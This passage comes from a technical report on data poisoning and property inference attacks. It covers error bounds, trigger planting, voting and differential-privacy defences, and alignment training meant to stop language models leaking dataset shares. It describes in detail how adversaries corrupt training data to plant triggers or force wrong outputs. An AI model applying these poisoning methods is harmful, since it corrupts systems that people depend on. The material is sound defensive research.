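Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, showed that if a rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly, learning remains possible as long as the number of corrupted examples grows more slowly than the sample size n. If a fixed share p of the examples is corrupted, learning can fail completely, for example with linear rules through the origin. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* then showed that the error for a fixed share is of order d·p, where d is the VC dimension, for any sample of at least 1/p examples.

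The factor d arises because the adversary can use its whole budget on whichever test input is drawn. Suppose d = 10 and p = 1%, nine inputs each make up just under 2% of the clean data, and the tenth input makes up the rest (own example). Each input has only one correct label, but the learner doesn't know it in advance. When one of the nine is the test input, the adversary reverses the labels of about half its examples, and the learner can only guess, so the overall error is about 9%. An adversary who has to use the same poisoned data for all test inputs can do this to only one of the nine, and the error is about 1%.

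A learner can keep the error to that order by splitting its data into about 7pn parts, training a model on each and taking a majority vote. The adversary can poison at most a seventh of the parts, so it can change the vote at an input only if at least 5/14 of the models would be wrong there without the poisoning. This is rare if the models are reasonably accurate. However large the dataset is, each part has only about 1/(7p) examples, or 14 at p = 1%, so each model's error is of order d·p.

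High-dimensional data can be vulnerable even without such a carefully chosen distribution. Gao and colleagues studied linear rules through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. They found that poisoning a share of order 1/√d of the training data is enough to prevent learning by a method that outputs a rule from this class.

Deterministic learners face a more serious obstacle when clean labels are uncertain. In the single-input problem described earlier, a useful learner has to switch from 0 to 1 as label 1 becomes more common, so at some frequency of label 1 both answers are reasonably likely. By concentration of measure, nearly every sample drawn at that frequency can be made to produce either answer by changing at most roughly √n examples. The adversary sees the test label and makes the learner give the other answer. A majority vote on 10,000 tosses of a fair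 coin is wrong half the time without poison, but 150 changes are enough to make it wrong more than 99% of the time.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* states the result as an error of at least twice the best rule's risk, plus a term that depends on the poison. Chornomaz and colleagues describe it as an error close to 1. The two descriptions agree in the coin example, where the best rule's risk is one half.

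Near-optimality leads to much the same failure against a weaker adversary (own derivation). In the fair-coin example, this adversary knows the test label but not the sample. It supplies a share p of the data, all with the opposite label, which makes that label more probable by p in the mixture. If ε(n) < p, a learner that meets Definition 6 must predict the wrong label with probability at least 1 − δ(n), even if its training is randomized. Its clean excess risk is still zero, since both labels are equally likely on a fresh toss.

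Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this with a method borrowed from differential privacy. Their learner picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the rule's number of training errors, so changing a few examples changes the probabilities only a little. The excess error under attack is of order √(dp), up to logarithms, where d is the VC dimension. No learner can improve on this order, a result that extends the earlier single-input limit of √p to VC dimension d.

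A simplified version with one input and a large sample shows where the square root comes from (own derivation). Suppose the learner's probability of answering 1 rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the share of 1s in the data goes from ½ − w to ½ + w. Without poison, this randomness lowers accuracy by at most w/4. An adversary who can move the share of 1s by p can add p/(2w) to the loss. The total is smallest at w = √(2p), where it is about 0.71√p, or 7% for p = 1%. With d equally common inputs, the adversary can concentrate on one of them, so dp replaces p in these formulas. The learner can lose half of the 7% even when nobody attacks, so a learner of this kind is not near-optimal.

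Hiding the learner's random choices from the adversary doesn't improve the achievable guarantee. Chornomaz and colleagues show how to convert any randomised learner into one with the same guarantee against an adversary who sees those choices. Collecting more data doesn't remove the excess error either, because for every learner there is a single distribution on which the adversary can force an excess error of order √(dp) at infinitely many sample sizes.

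In experiments with nearest neighbours, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network, Gao and colleagues observed that the more accurate methods could also be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two common ways to reduce overfitting, did not help. Gao and colleagues suggest that models which memorise their data are easier to mislead. The pattern also fits the argument from near-optimality, but the methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to distinguish between the two explanations.

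### Which claims need near-optimality

The attacks differ in what the adversary must know and which learners they apply to. The table lists the least the adversary must know for the arguments above to hold. In every case the adversary also knows the clean distribution.

| Attack | Further knowledge needed | Learners covered |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger or property leak, proved from Definition 6 | None | Near-optimal on the training mixtures |
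| Wrong answer on a test example with an uncertain label | Test label | Near-optimal, with ε(n) below p |
| Overall error of p/(1 − p) or 2p | None | Any with a deterministic model |
| Overall error of ½·p/(1 − p) or 3p/2 | None | Any |
| Error of order d·p on targeted inputs, or excess error of order √(dp) | Test example | Any |
| Chosen bad outcome through about √n replacements | Whole sample | Deterministic, if the outcome is already possible |
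| Error near 1 on targeted inputs with uncertain labels | Whole sample and test example | Deterministic |

Only the top two rows depend on near-optimality. They concern particular distributions, so they need a guarantee on the mixtures that the attack would create. The rows that cover any learner describe worst cases. For each learner, the damage occurs on at least one clean distribution, but a particular dataset may be much safer.

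If a model is near-optimal on its training distribution, a small share of poison cannot greatly reduce its overall accuracy, provided the adversary hasn't seen the sample and the test example is independent of the training data. The bound can therefore be used to check reports of such losses. If 5% poison lowers a model's clean accuracy by 20 percentage points, its clean excess risk is at least 0.2. By the bound, its excess risk on the training mixture is then at least 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.14 (own calculation). The model was far from optimal on the mixture, so learning the poisoned distribution well cannot explain the whole loss.

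## What a defender can change and what it costs

Suppose 2% of the emails in a spam filter's training data mention an unfamiliar product, and all of them carry the label "spam". A spammer may have started a campaign for the product, or a rival of the product's maker may have submitted the emails so that the filter will block genuine mail. If the emails and labels have the same distribution in both cases, so does the trained filter, whatever the learning algorithm. Suppose the filter marks a share s of such emails as spam. If the campaign is real, this adds 0.02 × (1 − s) to its excess risk. If the emails are poison, the attack succeeds on a share s. A learner that holds the attack to 50% has to accept an excess risk of 0.01 when the campaign is real. (Figures without a named source in this section are own calculations.)

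The earlier argument about a single input extends to any distribution. Suppose the distribution H of some honest population equals the training mixture D̃. A learner that sees only examples produces the same models with the same probabilities on both. If it is (ε, δ)-Bayes-optimal on H, it is also (ε, δ)-Bayes-optimal on D̃, so it follows the poison wherever ignoring the poison would increase its expected loss by more than ε(n). A learner that resists the poison there must violate the guarantee on H.

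An adversary who can only add data can imitate exactly those honest populations in which every kind of example keeps at least 1 − p of its clean frequency (own derivation). An adversary who can also remove records can imitate more populations. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proves that an adversary can turn N draws from one distribution into N draws from another by changing, on average, a number of draws equal to N times the total variation distance between the distributions. One of its proofs constructs a second, "perfectly legit" distribution that is close to the real one but has a different right answer at a chosen input, so every learner fails on one of the two.

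A defender therefore has to give up accuracy on some honest populations, give the learner information beyond the examples, or restrict what the adversary can see.

### Narrowing the distributions

The attack proofs rely on a guarantee that covers the poisoned mixtures. A defender can remove that premise by limiting the learner to rules that cannot represent the poisoned pattern. The easiest case is the random Census feature, which is unrelated to everything else in the data. Once the defender deletes it, the training data, including the poison, has the same distribution in the low-share and high-share worlds, so no attack on the trained model can tell them apart. Deleting the feature does not reduce accuracy here, though it would if the feature really did predict income in the population.

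Deleting gender or race from the data works less well, because correlated attributes still carry the information (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020, *Attribute Privacy*). A fairness constraint goes further by restricting the model's predictions. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (Naidu, 2026) uses equalized odds, which requires the model to give positive predictions at the same rate to people in both groups who have the same true label. The defender trains a model on one distribution, then fine-tunes it on data from the other with a penalty for violating this rule. On a census income dataset, the accuracy gap that measures leakage fell from about 15% to under 4%. The method needs data from the other distribution, and the threat model does not include poisoning.

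Naidu also claims to bound the attacker's advantage by the remaining violation of equalized odds times a measure of how much the groups' shares differ. But the proof compares one model's positive predictions on two populations, while the attacker has to distinguish two possible models. If training in one world produced a model that labels everyone 1 and training in the other produced one that labels everyone 0, both would satisfy equalized odds, and a single query would tell them apart (own counterexample). The experiments are better evidence for the defence than the bound. The constraint also makes the model miss real differences between groups.

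A defender can also narrow the class by assuming a known distribution of inputs. This lowers Blanc's limit for nasty noise to p, but a learner that relies on the assumption can misclassify a natural change in the inputs as tampering.

### Record sources and trusted samples

If the learner is also given the source of each record, the premise that it sees only examples no longer holds. Suppose ten companies pool equal amounts of data and one of them poisons its share, so p = 0.1. In the earlier example with shares of 0.3 and 0.7, an input with label 1 in 37% of clean cases gets Bayes label 1 in one world and 0 in the other. If the learner instead finds the majority label within each company's data and gives each company one vote, the nine honest companies vote 0 in both worlds, provided each has enough records. The adversary then loses nine to one, but an honest company would lose by the same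 margin if its customers really were different.

This works only if one party cannot pose as several. It does little against a collective of a thousand users who each change one record. Secure computation protects the joint training but, as Chase and colleagues note, offers no practical way to check that a party's data is correct, so it is no substitute.

With a trusted sample, the premise that every example comes from the mixture no longer holds. In the single-input example with 20% poison, a majority vote on 5,000 mixed records gives the wrong label with probability at least 98%, while a vote on 150 trusted records gives the right one with probability at least 95%. A trusted sample is much less useful against a new trigger, because it contains no examples of the trigger. The defender could have the learner ignore every pattern absent from the sample, but the learner would also miss genuine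 new patterns. The sample needs about 3,000 records to have a 95% chance of including a pattern that occurs in one of every 1,000 clean records. It also goes out of date, and the learner will then resist legitimate changes that happened after the sample was collected.

### Limiting queries

Restricting queries breaks the assumption that the adversary can read the model's labels on inputs it chooses. It leaves the model unchanged, so triggers and lost accuracy remain. To prevent the property leak, the limit would have to be very strict, since the averaging test needs only 24 queries when δ(n) = 0.05.

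Randomizing answers also gives little protection for the accuracy it loses. If the model reverses each answer with probability r, the number of queries needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2r)². Reversing a quarter of the answers raises that number from 24 to 96, but lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 70%.

The defender might instead refuse to answer when the model's confidence is below 60%. This hides the labels of the most uncertain inputs, but the refusals leak information. For example, with the same shares and 10% poison, suppose an input has label 1 in 25% of clean cases. A model with accurate probabilities has 55% confidence there in the low-share world and refuses to answer, but has 65% confidence in the high-share world and answers 0. Users whose cases are borderline even without poison also get no answer.

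### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect a randomised learner. Its parameter, ε_DP, is unrelated to the error function ε(n). A learner is ε_DP-differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any set of output models by at most e^ε_DP. A weaker version also allows a small additive term, δ_DP.

This protects individuals, but property inference concerns a whole group. Suppose 1,000 people each report a yes/no attribute, truthfully with probability 75% and falsely otherwise. One report changes the odds about that person by at most a factor of three. But if the true share is 30%, about 40% of the reports are yes, and if it is 70%, about 60% are. Sampling noise is only about 1.5 percentage points, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. *QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) gives the same explanation,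 that the noise usually has zero mean and so largely cancels in aggregate.

Differential privacy gives a weak guarantee against the attack by Chase and colleagues, although they remark that it gives none. Changing k records multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^(k·ε_DP), a bound that Zhang and colleagues note is meaningful only when k is small relative to the dataset. Moving a share from 30% to 70% among 900 clean records changes about 360 of them, so keeping the attacker's chance of winning below 60% requires an ε_DP of about 0.0011. With 1,000 training records in total, the data barely affect what such a private learner outputs. Given any two datasets with the same inputs and opposite labels, the learner fails to beat a coin toss on its training data at least a quarter of the time for at least one of them.

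They also believe that differential privacy could help only by lowering accuracy on both clean and poisoned data. Part of this follows from Theorem 9: any learner that prevents the leak must miss the required ε(n) or δ(n) on at least one of the poisoned mixtures. But the necessary loss can be small. In the worked example, with certainties spread evenly between the thresholds, a rule that gives the same labels in both worlds can have an excess risk of only 0.0036 in each mixture. The defender needs to know which property to hide to find that rule. Differential privacy adds noise without that knowledge, so it can reduce accuracy much more for the same protection.

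### How far k records can move an attacker's objective

Differential privacy does help against small amounts of poison. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, describe an attack by a cost that the adversary wants to reduce, such as the share of trigger inputs that don't get the chosen label. They average this cost over the learner's randomness. If the cost is never negative and the adversary changes at most k records, then

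cost after poisoning ≥ e^(−k·ε_DP) × cost before poisoning.

The proof changes one record at a time and applies the definition k times. It holds even if the adversary has read the whole training set, as long as it can't see the learner's random choices. To cut the cost to a tenth, the adversary must therefore change at least ln(10)/ε_DP records, or 24 when ε_DP = 0.1. For the weaker version with δ_DP, the bound can reach zero. It does so at 93 records when ε_DP = 0.1, δ_DP = 10⁻⁵ and the cost starts at its maximum of 1.

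At a fixed poisoned share, k grows with the dataset and the protection disappears. The table uses p = 1%.

| Training examples n | Changed records k | Least remaining cost at ε_DP = 0.1 | ε_DP that prevents more than a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 37% | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.005% | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | practically zero | 0.00007 |

Lowering ε_DP as n grows keeps the protection but makes the learner less accurate. For a finite class, a standard private learner chooses among rules at random, using the method Chornomaz and colleagues borrowed from differential privacy. With 1,000 rules, the usual bound is that this adds at most about 20/ε_DP errors, at 95% confidence. Preventing more than a halving at 1% poison then adds up to 29 percentage points of error at every sample size, because ε_DP must shrink in proportion to 1/n. If the adversary has a fixed 250 records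 instead, the same protection at a million examples adds at most 0.7 points. Differential privacy is therefore much better suited to attacks with a constant number of poisoned examples than to those in the leak theorem, where p is fixed.

Ma and colleagues also attacked two kinds of private learner. The attacks worked once the adversary could change enough records, but they did less damage than the bound permits. Either the protection is stronger than the bound implies, or better attacks exist.

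### Hiding facts about the whole dataset

Other definitions protect the group facts directly. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the share in a particular dataset, such as a hospital's patients, from the share in the population it came from. The property inference game concerns the population share. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen and Ohrimenko, 2022) starts from pairs of distributions that an observer should not be able to tell apart, such as populations with 45% and 55% high earners. For each pair, the probability of any set of outputs may differ by at most a factor of e^ε_dist, plus a small δ_dist. The paper's main mechanism adds noise in proportion to the distance between the expected results under the two distributions.

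They tested it by releasing five statistics about 100 people from the Adult census dataset, including average age and average working hours. The secret was whether 45% or 55% of the people had high incomes. At ε_dist = 1, the combined error was 35 for the basic version and 13 for a version that adds noise only in the direction in which the secret moves the statistics. Group differential privacy had an error of about 1,540.

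The basic version is much better than that baseline but still very inaccurate. An error of 35 across five statistics with equal noise means that average age is typically off by about 16 years. The guarantee at ε_dist = 1 is also weak, since it allows an attacker to win about 73% of the time, and the tested attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence. At ε_dist = 0.1, the attack's accuracy fell to near 50%, but that setting needs ten times as much noise. More records would not reduce the noise needed for the averages, because it has to hide the difference between the two populations' average ages, which stays the same.

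These mechanisms also need adjusting for poisoned classifiers (own observation). A classifier's label depends on a threshold, so poison can make the label differ between the two worlds when it would otherwise be the same. A defender who sets the noise using clean data alone would then add too little. Averages don't have this problem, because data-oblivious poison moves them by the same amount in both worlds and so can't widen the gap the noise has to hide.

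QuanText, from September 2026, is a newer mechanism for releasing text. The defender lists the attributes to preserve, such as topic and sentiment, and prepares a set of candidate distributions for them. The mechanism picks at random among the few candidates closest to the real data, and a language model rewrites each text to fit the chosen distribution. For a single attribute with ten candidates and a random choice among the nearest five, the attacker's chance of guessing the secret at most doubles (own derivation). A more random choice reveals less but moves the released data further from the real data, so readers can miss a real change in topics or sentiment.

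The formal guarantee covers any attack and any prior distribution of the data, and it carries over to models trained on the released text. It should therefore also cover poison that was in the data before the rewriting (own observation). But Wang, Lin and Fanti prove it only under ideal conditions. The guarantee weakens when writing style depends on content, and it is hard to estimate by how much. For real datasets they therefore rely on experiments against known attacks, in which QuanText balanced privacy and usefulness better than the other methods they tried.

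### When better learners are safer

Wang, Levine and Feizi's lethal dose conjecture concerns the prediction at one input. If the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get that prediction right, then with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. By this measure, a learner that needs less data can tolerate more poisoned examples, whereas the arguments so far make accuracy look like a liability.

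The conjecture has been proved for several problems. In one, a learner must memorise unrelated labels for m equally common inputs. It needs about m examples before it is likely to have seen a given input, while the adversary has to change only that input's share of the data, about N/m of the N records. The general argument uses two distributions with different right answers. If their total variation distance is d, the learner needs at least on the order of 1/d examples to tell them apart, and the adversary has to change dN records to make them identical.

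The conjectured limit is too low for noisy labels, as a counterexample constructed for this report shows. If an input has label 1 with probability 0.51, a majority vote needs about 4,100 examples to be right 90% of the time. The conjecture then limits the tolerable share of poison to around 0.02%, but a vote over a very large dataset stays correct until the adversary adds nearly 2%. The ratio between these two percentages grows without limit as the probability approaches one half, so a constant factor can't account for it.

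Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence by Levine and Feizi, comes within a constant factor of the conjectured limit if it uses the most data-efficient learner. Like the earlier defence against targeted poisoning, it takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. A hash function assigns each record to one of K parts according to its own content. Inserting or removing a record therefore affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote and reduces the winner's lead by at most two. The prediction is guaranteed to stay the same if the number of insertions and removals is less than half the lead. For example, with 50,000 records in 250 parts, if the winner gets 150 votes and the runner-up gets 60, the guarantee covers at least 44 changes, or 0.09% of the data.

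More parts give more votes but leave each model with less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi made up for some of the missing data with data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images. With augmentation, the models reached about the same accuracy using half the data on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and a quarter to a third of the data on GTSRB, a set of traffic sign images. They could then use more parts, and at similar certified accuracy the defense tolerated roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB.

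These results are compatible with the leak theorem and the trigger bound, because this kind of vote is not near-optimal on every mixture. Suppose a million emails are split into 5,000 parts of 200, with one model trained on each part, and 90% of the models would correctly label an email containing a trigger word if there were no poison. The certificate then covers just under 2,000 changes, so 1,000 poisoned emails can't plant the trigger. But if the same 1,000 emails came from a real spam campaign, they wouldn't change the vote's result either, and this would add 0.001 to its excess risk. A learner with ε(n) well below 0.001 on that data would have to fit those emails.

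The protection disappears once the poison reaches most parts. With 10% poison, each part of 200 records contains about 20 poisoned ones, far more than the certificate allows. Voting can then make a property leak more reliable. If each of 101 models gives an input label 1 with probability 60% in the low-share world and 40% in the high-share world, their vote is 1 about 98% of the time in the low-share world and 2% in the high-share world (own calculation). A data-efficient learner is safer when the poison is rare and the correct label is easy to learn, but the leak theorem concerns a fixed share of poison and inputs whose labels are uncertain.

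### Alignment training for language models

In 2026, Huang and colleagues tested whether alignment training, which adjusts a language model's behaviour after fine-tuning, can hide a property. The defender chooses a target share and trains the model until its generated text matches that share. The researchers adapted two common methods. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the defender gives the model pairs of outputs and marks one in each pair as better, favouring outputs about women if too few generated patients are women. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model generates a batch of outputs and receives a reward for those that bring the share closer to the target.

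One test used Llama-1 and the patient conversations from the earlier attacks, with the same true shares of women (30%, 50% or 70%) and a target of 50%. The table gives results for chat-completion mode, where the earlier attacks worked best. Errors are in percentage points. Always guessing 50% would give an average error of about 13 points.

| Defence | Error of counting attack | Error of word-frequency attack | Answer quality (F1) |
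|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| Training on a rebalanced sample | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 9.2 | 28.9 | 0.802 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |

Alignment defeated the counting attack with almost no loss of quality. The word-frequency attack still did better than guessing, because the training controls the share of women and not the words that go with it. Rebalancing the data protected against both attacks here, but it requires access to the original data and a new round of fine-tuning. It also lowered accuracy from 37% to 35% in a second test, on medical calculations with Qwen-2.5, while DPO and GRPO left accuracy at 37%. The second test is weak evidence of protection, though, because there was little leakage to prevent. Without a defence, the counting attack had an error of 1.0 point, compared with 1.3 for a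 constant guess.

DPO's error of 17.4 points is higher than guessing would give, which may be a weakness. Its outputs were on average 4.3 points from the target. If they overshot, with about 54% women when the true share was 30% and 46% when it was 70%, the average error would be about 17 points, close to the reported figure. An attacker who knew about the overshoot could work backwards from it (own inference). On prompts outside the alignment training, DPO changed the correlation between the word "his" and the share of women from −0.93 to +0.54, while the correlation for "her" stayed at about 0.9. An attacker who aligned their shadow models the same way could learn to use such patterns, but Huang and colleagues don't report that test.

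In the terms used for classifiers, alignment removes the premise that the model reproduces its training distribution. The defender has to choose in advance which property to protect, and the model will then fail to reflect real changes in that property's share. The target share also has to be independent of the true share, which is the secret. When Huang and colleagues set a target of 5% for mental disorders, whose true share was 5.1%, DPO made the counting attack more accurate, reducing its error from 2.9 points to 0.6. The tests involved no poison. The attack on question-answering mode suggested earlier might get round this defence, because the planted link could show in the model's answers even if the share of women among the generated patients matched the target.
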